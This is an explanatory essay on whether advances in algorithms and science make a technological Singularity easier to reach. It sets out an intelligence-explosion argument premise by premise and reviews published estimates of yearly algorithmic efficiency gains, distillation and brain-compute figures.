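# Whether Advances in Science and Algorithms Make a Technological Singularity Easier to Reach

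## What a Singularity is and what it would take to start one

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical, self-sustaining acceleration of technological progress, driven by machines that improve machines. The most commonly proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Nobody knows how much computing power, knowledge and effort it would take to start this process. According to one common argument, the amount shrinks as science advances, because people who understand a problem better can solve it with fewer resources. A Singularity would then become easier to reach with each good idea about algorithms or the brain, even if computers stopped getting faster. This argument combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

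The statistician Irving John Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his reasoning does not depend on when it happens.

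Good wrote that to design the first such machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had written that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton". They could then teach this machine how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

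In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word "Singularity" for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human. He chose the word because our models of the future would stop working at that point. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it decades earlier in a conversation about accelerating technological progress, but Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. He expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030.

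Good's and Vinge's ideas both differ from the familiar observation that technology changes faster than it used to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mixing up three ideas. The first is accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, technology builds on itself, typically along smooth curves that permit forecasts. Vinge's idea is that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do, and Good's is the feedback loop. In their strong forms, these ideas conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in chip performance to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the AI makes no difference to the trend.

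General acceleration is also far older than computers, and it was the work of human brains. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes figures from the economist Robin Hanson that have the economy doubling every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every fifteen years in the industrial era.

An increase in speed can also be mistaken for an intelligence explosion. Hutter, a computer scientist, defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, and an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. The first can happen without the second. If someone simulates a whole society on a computer and then doubles the computer's speed, the inhabitants think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast, so they notice nothing. Hutter also questions whether one program is more intelligent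 than another if both give the same output for every input and one is just faster. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts that Toby Walsh later used the dog as an objection to the Singularity itself, arguing that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess.

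The dog is a somewhat misleading example for AI research. A dog cannot do AI research at any speed, but a system that can already do it will get more done if it runs faster or in more copies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this kind of growth an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent. It remains unclear how far adding researchers can make up for a lack of talent. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to substitute for one genius.

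"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, which Hutter uses to mean an infinite change in finite time. He adds that the laws of physics probably rule one out. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and suggests that a curve heading towards one might fit the growth of AI for a while and then stop fitting. The argument about knowledge requires only the looser sense, in which progress keeps speeding up over a long period without increasing outside help.

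### Computing power, hardware and software

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. Hutter cites estimates that put the human brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. A computer running at that speed for a day would perform roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP.

AI developers use computing power, or "compute", both to train models, by adjusting their internal numbers using a great deal of data, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Training compute largely determines how capable an AI is, while inference compute determines how many copies can work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate,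 OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes an AI that matches expert researchers and needs no more compute to run than current models do.

Hardware means chips and the machines that contain them. Software here means everything else that makes AI better: algorithms, data and training methods. A software advance can reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level or to run it, and an AI that contributed to either could start a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* sorts the possible loops by how much of the industry they involve. In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs improvements in chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest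 delays. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, while new hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

A software intelligence explosion is the purest test of the idea that knowledge can substitute for hardware, and Hutter finds it implausible. Hutter argues that with a fixed amount of compute per individual, intelligence must stay bounded even if algorithms improve. That seems right, but the limit could be high, and the argument doesn't establish how far today's algorithms fall short of the best that the same hardware could run.

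### Two meanings of "threshold"

Writers on this subject often refer to the threshold for an intelligence explosion, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some people use "threshold" to mean the least computing power, knowledge and effort needed to build an AI that can do AI research. Others mean the point at which progress becomes self-sustaining because each round of AI-made improvement is more than enough to produce the next. Chan and colleagues use the second meaning when they write that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which offers a rough calculation that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. The paper's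 test is whether AI could speed up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

In Yudkowsky's 2007 version of the self-sustaining condition, each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to only half of another, a first gain grows to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, approaching a total of 2, and the process fades out. At nine-tenths, the total is 10. Above one, the total keeps growing until something changes. A loop that fails the condition can therefore still multiply the benefit of a discovery several times, and from outside, its early stages might look much like those of a self-sustaining loop.

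The term "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that helps to build better AI, is also used inconsistently. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous research. Recursive self-improvement is already happening on the loosest of these definitions, but we can't infer from this whether it will sustain itself.

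A Singularity must meet an entry requirement to start and a self-sustaining condition to continue. An advance that makes the entry requirement easier to meet does not by itself make the self-sustaining condition easier to meet.

### The argument, premise by premise

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), gave an early and fairly complete statement of the case that knowledge brings AI closer. They wrote that its arrival could be sped up by more hardware, better algorithms (as in chess programs), very large datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science, and the incentives to make money and to get there first. They also listed "speed bumps": chips might stop improving at their historical rate, researchers might use up the easy discoveries, society might collapse, or people might decide not to build AI. Hutter considers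 this last obstacle the most likely, though not very likely.

Both lists concern how soon people build the first human-level AI, so they belong with the entry requirement. The exhaustion of easy discoveries is the item that most plainly reaches further, because an AI doing research would face the harder problems too. Getting from these lists to a Singularity takes five premises:

1. There is an entry requirement for building an AI able to do AI research.
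2. Better algorithms and better science reduce it.
3. People rarely lose knowledge once they have it, so the requirement keeps falling.
4. An AI past the requirement would reduce it further.
5. The gains from the AI's research outrun the growing difficulty of research.

Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest treatment of premise 1, the entry requirement, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and thinks Good set it much too high. An AI does not have to surpass people at everything to improve AI. It could be very good at computer science and still poor at, say, charming people. Natural selection has no foresight and cannot write a computer science paper, but it produced human intelligence by searching through something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers search far fewer designs but choose them far more cleverly. Yudkowsky concludes that quality of thought and quantity of computation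 can substitute for each other to some extent, so the entry requirement is a range of combinations of the two rather than a single amount of compute. This also makes premise 2 plausible, since better algorithms would allow a given result with less computation.

Where in that range an explosion would start is mostly guesswork. Yudkowsky suggests an upper limit of the AI equivalent of John von Neumann, running fast and in many parallel copies, because if that could not build something better than itself, neither could we. The paper's guess is that the requirement lies well below this limit but well above an improved version of existing programming tools.

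Yudkowsky also points out that researchers keep trying new combinations of cleverness and computation, and that none has yet set off an explosion. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from a record of failures, gives the next attempt a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. After ten failures, that is one in twelve. But the chance of at least one success in the following ten attempts is 10/21, almost even, which shows why a long run of failures is less reassuring than it feels. The rule treats all attempts as alike, though, and these surely aren't, because later ones start with more knowledge and compute.

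Walsh also questions why the human level should be critical. The best reply is that it matters only because humans currently do the research. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. If the same is true of AI, people must supply nearly all the improvements until AI can do competitive computer science. The shift from people to AI may be less abrupt than this implies. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete. Evidently, an AI system needs less ability to do part of AI research than to do all of it.

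Even experts can be very uncertain about how far computers are from matching the brain's power. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If so, Vinge thought, the hardware of the day might have been short by a factor of ten billion.

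Premise 3, that the requirement keeps falling, follows partly from logic. The entry requirement is the amount of resources needed for the least demanding known method. A new discovery adds a method without removing any, so it can lower this minimum but cannot raise it. In practice, though, companies keep methods secret, and a society that collapsed could forget many of them. Even if the requirement never rises, it might level off while it is still more than anyone can supply.

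Premise 4 is close to Good's 1962 proposal, in which the machine designs a more economical successor. If an AI can do AI research, some of that research would probably reduce the cost of building such an AI.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. The simplest argument for a Singularity, which Hutter takes from Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, starts from computers that double in speed every two years. Once human-level AIs running on those computers do the research, their first doubling takes two years. The next also takes two years of work, but the AIs now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ..., adds up to four years, so speed becomes infinite within four years.

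All of this depends on each doubling requiring the same amount of work. If each one requires twice as much as the last, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If each requires three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of condition using a much richer economic model, in which growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops overcome diminishing returns. Economists measure this balance with a single number, the returns to research.

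If only premises 1 to 3 are true, an AI able to do AI research becomes cheaper to build as knowledge accumulates. It probably arrives sooner than it would through better hardware alone, and more companies and governments can afford one. These would be large changes, but none of them is a Singularity. As Ord notes, AI that improves AI might merely multiply the speed of progress, or its gains might quickly fizzle out. Adding premise 4 without premise 5 changes little, because the AI would keep finding improvements but each would take longer to find than the last.

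Premises 2 and 5 may even work against each other. Each algorithm that people discover in advance makes the first AI researcher cheaper to build, but also leaves that AI one fewer discovery to make. If the easiest improvements come first, the first AI researchers could face harder remaining problems in a world that reached the entry requirement through decades of clever research than in one that got there early by spending more on hardware.

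## How better algorithms reduce the computing power AI needs

Premise 2, that better algorithms and better science reduce the entry requirement, has more data behind it than any other premise, at least for algorithms. Developers regularly match last year's AI systems with less computing power, and nobody seriously doubts that better software is part of the reason. Researchers disagree about the rate. Depending on what they count, they estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 60.

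### How an innovation shifts the curve

On a graph of capability against training compute, each method has a curve that rises as developers use more compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so developers can reach any given capability with less compute. The size of this shift, called the innovation's compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10^25 FLOP to reach some level and the new one takes 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is 4.

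An algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 lets a developer train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, or spend 10^25 FLOP on a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 with the old method. Researchers call this larger figure "effective compute", which equals the physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that such gains also matter for followers, who can catch up soon after a leader's breakthrough if the innovation is easy to copy.

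Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that gains from hardware and software multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5, so the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold each year. The paper's deliberately cautious estimate is that effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so algorithms contribute a factor of between 2 and 3.

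Some important innovations bring larger gains as training runs grow, whereas the simple picture of parallel old and new curves assumes the same gain at every scale. This effect is hard to see among recent models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports no statistically significant change since 2022 in how strongly compute raises scores on one widely used benchmark (a standard test for AI models).

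### Chess, and a cheap copy of GPT-2

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare it with Deep Junior, a program that played Kasparov to a draw in 2003 using about 0.015 trillion. Better chess programming had apparently reduced the computing speed needed to compete with Kasparov to a hundredth in six years, a compute-equivalent gain of 100, or a factor of about 2.2 a year.

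A different comparison gives a much smaller number. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, which is about twenty years newer. With Stockfish's algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 title using about one-fiftieth of the compute, which means algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. On this evidence, hardware contributed more than algorithms. Deep Blue explains part of the discrepancy, because it used an exceptional amount of computing power even for its time, which makes later programs look very efficient by comparison.

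Christiano's main point is that the relative importance of software and hardware depends on the target. If the target is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old algorithms gain so little strength from each doubling of compute that almost no amount of compute would be enough. The entry requirement resembles this case because it concerns a level of ability that no existing method has reached. Gains measured on tasks AI mastered long ago may therefore understate how much a new method helps at the highest levels of ability.

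Language models are a more recent example. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat now produces a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73, about 1/600 as much.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suggests how this factor of 600 might break down:

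- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from optimization, which means getting the same calculations through the chips more efficiently
- 8 from better training data

The hardware figure comes from an estimate that computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year. The other three are guesses that multiply to about the right total. Data gets the largest share because GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. Excluding hardware, Byrnes's factors multiply to 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. The learning algorithms alone account for less than 1.3 times a year.

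We can check some of this against an earlier copy of GPT-2, which Karpathy made in 2024 for $672. Hans Gundlach (2026) estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that hardware had become about 10 times cheaper by then and that Karpathy's run needed about a third of the original's FLOP. That leaves a factor of just over 2 for better use of the chips, close to Byrnes's figure for optimization. But Gundlach's hardware factor is larger than Byrnes's, and if hardware accounts for a factor of 10 in nanochat's 600, software accounts for a factor of only 60. Gundlach also warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, mostly because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text.

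### How fast the requirement falls

A single case can't establish a general rate, so researchers have studied many models. Hernandez and Brown made an early attempt with image recognition. Their best-known result is that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a breakthrough system from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, a factor of about 44, or 1.7 a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites this result as a reason for falling training costs.

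The standard reference for language models has been *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year that is usually rounded to 3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

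This estimate is now partly out of date because it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2023 has come in post-training, where developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has also acknowledged a serious objection from the economist Parker Whitfill. The paper's statistical model assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Because their software actually differs, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

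Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k describes how much compute raises capability, and b describes the quality of the software. To find k, the researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share their data and algorithms and differ mainly in size, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average k was 0.168. With this figure they could calculate b for all the other models, and among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute-equivalent gain over a year is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

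The weakest part of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. When k is low, better software has to account for more of the progress, and making up for worse software would take more compute. Both effects raise the estimate. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies 20× a year. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1's result is so different, and they trust it less than the others.

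Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did a similar calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes on half of its attempts. They subtracted the effect of growing compute from the growth of the time horizon and found software progress of about 3.5× per year. The uncertainty is again large, because they estimated the effect of compute from only two model families.

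All these statistical methods measure software progress as the part of AI progress that compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. Any error in the other numbers therefore distorts the estimate of software progress, and most companies no longer publish how much compute they use.

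Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses relatively little statistics to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2023 and 2025. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to measure the rate of decline. The weighted average of these rates is a factor of about 60 a year, and the median is 16. In one typical pair of models, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the compute.

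Each of Scher's lines runs through at most eight models, so a single unusual model can change its slope a lot. The rates for individual score levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic in the comments objected that newer models get more training aimed at benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute when they run, which isn't counted in training compute. Still, the critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring.

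Running an AI has also become cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year.

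| Estimate | What it measures | Times per year | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute to predict text equally well | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for the same combined benchmark score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for the same time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Scher | Least training compute so far for the same index score | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
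| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model with the same score, without hardware gains | 3 | not stated for the overall rate |

Anson Ho, who reviewed most of these figures, gives a best guess that efficiency across all training, including post-training, improves by a factor of 10 a year. Ho puts an 80% chance on the true factor being between 2 and 50, but calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might be different on another day. The main argument for a yearly gain of several times is that unrelated methods and individual comparisons repeatedly support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a yearly factor of 2 to 5. The case for a factor as high as 10 depends more on post-training, where early reasoning models alone brought a gain of roughly 10 times on some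 science and maths benchmarks. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives a lower yearly factor of 6.3 in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

The most recent attempt to combine the evidence, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates and gets a lower figure still, about 2.5 times a year. It gives half the weight to the inference estimate, because the efficiency of running AI determines how many automated researchers a company can have. It gives a sixth of the weight to an estimate of just 1.1 times a year, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Tadepalli's figure and Ho's therefore measure different things, and we shouldn't expect them to agree.

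### How much of this is algorithms?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If software became 10 times more efficient every year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look very different. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network that replaced older designs for language in 2017 and 2018.

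Byrnes thinks that the core learning algorithms have improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply. The Transformer was a huge advance, but Byrnes estimates that later improvements to the core add up to less than a factor of 10 over about eight years, or roughly 30% a year. The largest, "mixture of experts", uses only part of the network for each piece of text and may be worth a factor of 2 or 3. Five other well-known changes together contribute less than a factor of 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of 2 for tricks that nobody has measured properly.

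If this is right, something must be inflating the higher estimates. Byrnes attributes the eight-month halving time to the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. This effect, which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can make one old invention look like a steady stream of new ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was running at about 4-fold a year. Over seven years this would come to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes considers absurd. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their theoretical speed that it uses falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the figure back up to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who counts the extra chips at 60% has already included that gain.

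Several readers disputed this account. One noted that Amodei was estimating the current rate and that progress may have been slower in earlier years. In 2020, Amodei's own team put the rate at about 1.7 times a year. Byrnes replied that the total would still have to be in the thousands. Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One was a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), which may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. One of that paper's authors answered that it covered only 2012 to mid-2023, and agreed that the later techniques were important. Byrnes, who acknowledges never having trained a language model, raised the estimate from a factor of 3 to 5 to the current factor of 10.

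Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun provides an independent check on these estimates. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can, always with the same data and the same eight chips. Using the contest as a stand-in for all progress since GPT-2, Gundlach estimates that efficiency has improved about 1.6 times a year, or about 2.2 times with improvements in data included. The 1.6 figure is higher than Byrnes's but well below the headline rates. The contest provides little evidence about innovations that help mainly in large models, and some of the winning tricks probably work only in small ones.

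Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Current models learn from text that developers have filtered, rewritten or generated with other AI systems, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Companies' spending suggests that better data makes a considerable difference. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue.

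There are good reasons not to accept Millidge's view entirely. Anson Ho notes that some studies try to exclude models trained on the output of other models, and still find very fast progress. The 2024 estimate is also hard to explain by better data, since it is based on how well models predict a fixed collection of text, and training on worked maths problems does little to improve that. Gundlach objects that people confuse better data with better use of data. GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text many times, and its developers didn't yet know how much text a model of a given size should have. Gundlach estimates that better text, in the same quantity, accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4 in the progress since GPT-2, but is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as advanced mathematics.

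It may not be possible to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Modern reasoning models learn by attempting problems with checkable answers, and collections of such problems were of little use for training until researchers had an algorithm that could learn from them. In self-play, which the Go program AlphaGo Zero used, the algorithm generates its own data.

The distinction between better algorithms and better data matters because the entry requirement includes human effort as well as compute. Once someone publishes a better algorithm, anyone can use it for free. A better dataset may consist of thousands of problems that experts wrote for a fee, in which case the developer has saved compute by paying for more human effort. Data also helps most with the kind of task it covers. If better data sharply reduces the compute needed to pass a maths exam, that is therefore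 weaker evidence about the compute needed to do AI research than an equal reduction from a better general algorithm.

### Distillation and the first system of its kind

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model, but an AI developer cannot use it to reach a new level of capability first. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute to train. Counting only the student's training, this is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, so anyone starting from nothing would have had to train both, using 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone.

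If the first AI that can do AI research takes 10^26 FLOP to train, a distilled copy might take 3 × 10^24. The copy can't come first, because it has to learn from a teacher model that already has the ability. Anson Ho argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't let anyone reach a higher level with the same 10^25. Most calculations of training compute leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation shows up in them as a large gain in efficiency.

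The output of existing models can still contribute to a better one. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from the company's very large GPT-4.5. If it did, at least some of the compute that went into GPT-4.5 should still count toward what o3 required.

Scher's "catch-up" progress is how quickly the computing power needed for a given ability falls after someone has reached it. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where better algorithms produce abilities that no model yet has. Scher deliberately includes distilled models, arguing that developers will normally use whatever models exist. This is reasonable for predicting how many companies and governments will be able to afford an AI researcher a year or two after the first one appears. For predicting the first one, rates of 16 to 60 times a year are probably much too high. Ho, Denain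 and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, and their figure of 6 times a year seems a better guide, as do the estimates around 3. These lower estimates also describe abilities that some model already had, so applying them to the first AI researcher involves a further guess.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, becomes more important once an AI can do the work of a researcher. Byrnes thinks it explains most of the threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models. A reader objected that distillation should give only a one-off gain, after which small models improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes replies that a better teacher makes a better student of the same size. A company can therefore shrink this year's best model further than last year's before it drops to a given score, so the cost of running a model that reaches that score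 keeps falling. If Byrnes is right, the first AI researcher could be enormously expensive to train, yet within months a company could have successors cheap enough to run in much larger numbers.

### What the rate means for the entry requirement

Suppose that an AI able to do AI research would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. If algorithms became 1.3 times as efficient each year, close to Byrnes's rate for core algorithms, the training would take about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP after five years. At 3 times a year it would take 4 × 10^23, and at 10 times a year 10^21. Ignoring limits on memory, a single H100 chip running at its peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 1,600 years for the original training run, but six days after five years of progress at the highest rate.

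The rate of algorithmic progress matters to governments that hope to control dangerous AI by monitoring large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that they would have to keep lowering the amount of compute at which monitoring starts, and that the policy would probably fail once a single consumer chip was enough to train dangerous AI. Small differences in the assumed rate can also change forecasts substantially. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which starts from the computing power of the brain, may have put human-level AI more than a decade too late because it underestimated software progress.

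How much sooner better algorithms let someone meet the computing requirement depends on how fast physical compute grows. Suppose the largest training run is 10,000 times too small. If physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it would close this gap in 6.6 years without any software progress. The table shows how much sooner the gap would close with better software, and how long software alone would take.

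| Software progress per year | Years to close the gap if compute grows fourfold a year | Years to close the gap if compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 5.6 | 35 |
| 3 times | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 4 |

The difference between algorithmic gains of 1.3 and 10 times a year changes the date by only about three years while compute is growing this fast, but would change it by three decades if compute stopped growing. The right-hand column comes closest to the claim that knowledge alone could bring a Singularity within reach. It is also the less reliable column, because it assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same pace without additional compute, and nearly all the estimates come from years when their compute was growing rapidly.

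## What brain science and other scientific knowledge contribute

Estimates of software progress measure how much less compute a developer needs to repeat something AI has already done. They can't measure the effect of a discovery that makes possible something no earlier method could do, however much compute it used. In a 2020 report, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguished incremental progress, which makes a working method steadily cheaper, from "breakthrough" progress, which takes training a sufficiently powerful AI from impossible or astronomically expensive to broadly feasible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on how Cotra's forecast has fared, illustrates a breakthrough with the aeroplane, which nobody could have built in 1900 but engineers could build in 1920.

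Any figure for the entry requirement is an estimate, and it can change even when the requirement does not. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found AI to be harder than they expected, most infamously after the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Those discoveries raised estimates of the requirement without raising the requirement itself. They may even have lowered it slightly by showing researchers some approaches to avoid. Similarly, a neuroscientist who showed that the brain computes less than we thought would lower the estimate without giving anyone a new way to build an AI.

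### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical system that can do AI research. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how much computation the brain performs. The main method was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match what it can do. A typical calculation assumes that perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, and that modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP). This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith finds plausible.

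As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from artificial systems that do roughly the job of the retina or the visual cortex. Another calculation set an upper limit using the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. Showing that some amount of computation is enough is also easier than showing that anything less would fail, so even if the estimate is sound, a method that works nothing like a brain might need less.

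A single H100 chip running at peak speed already exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure. But Carlsmith's estimates all assume "the right software", enough memory and fast enough connections. Developers produce that software by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's report uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

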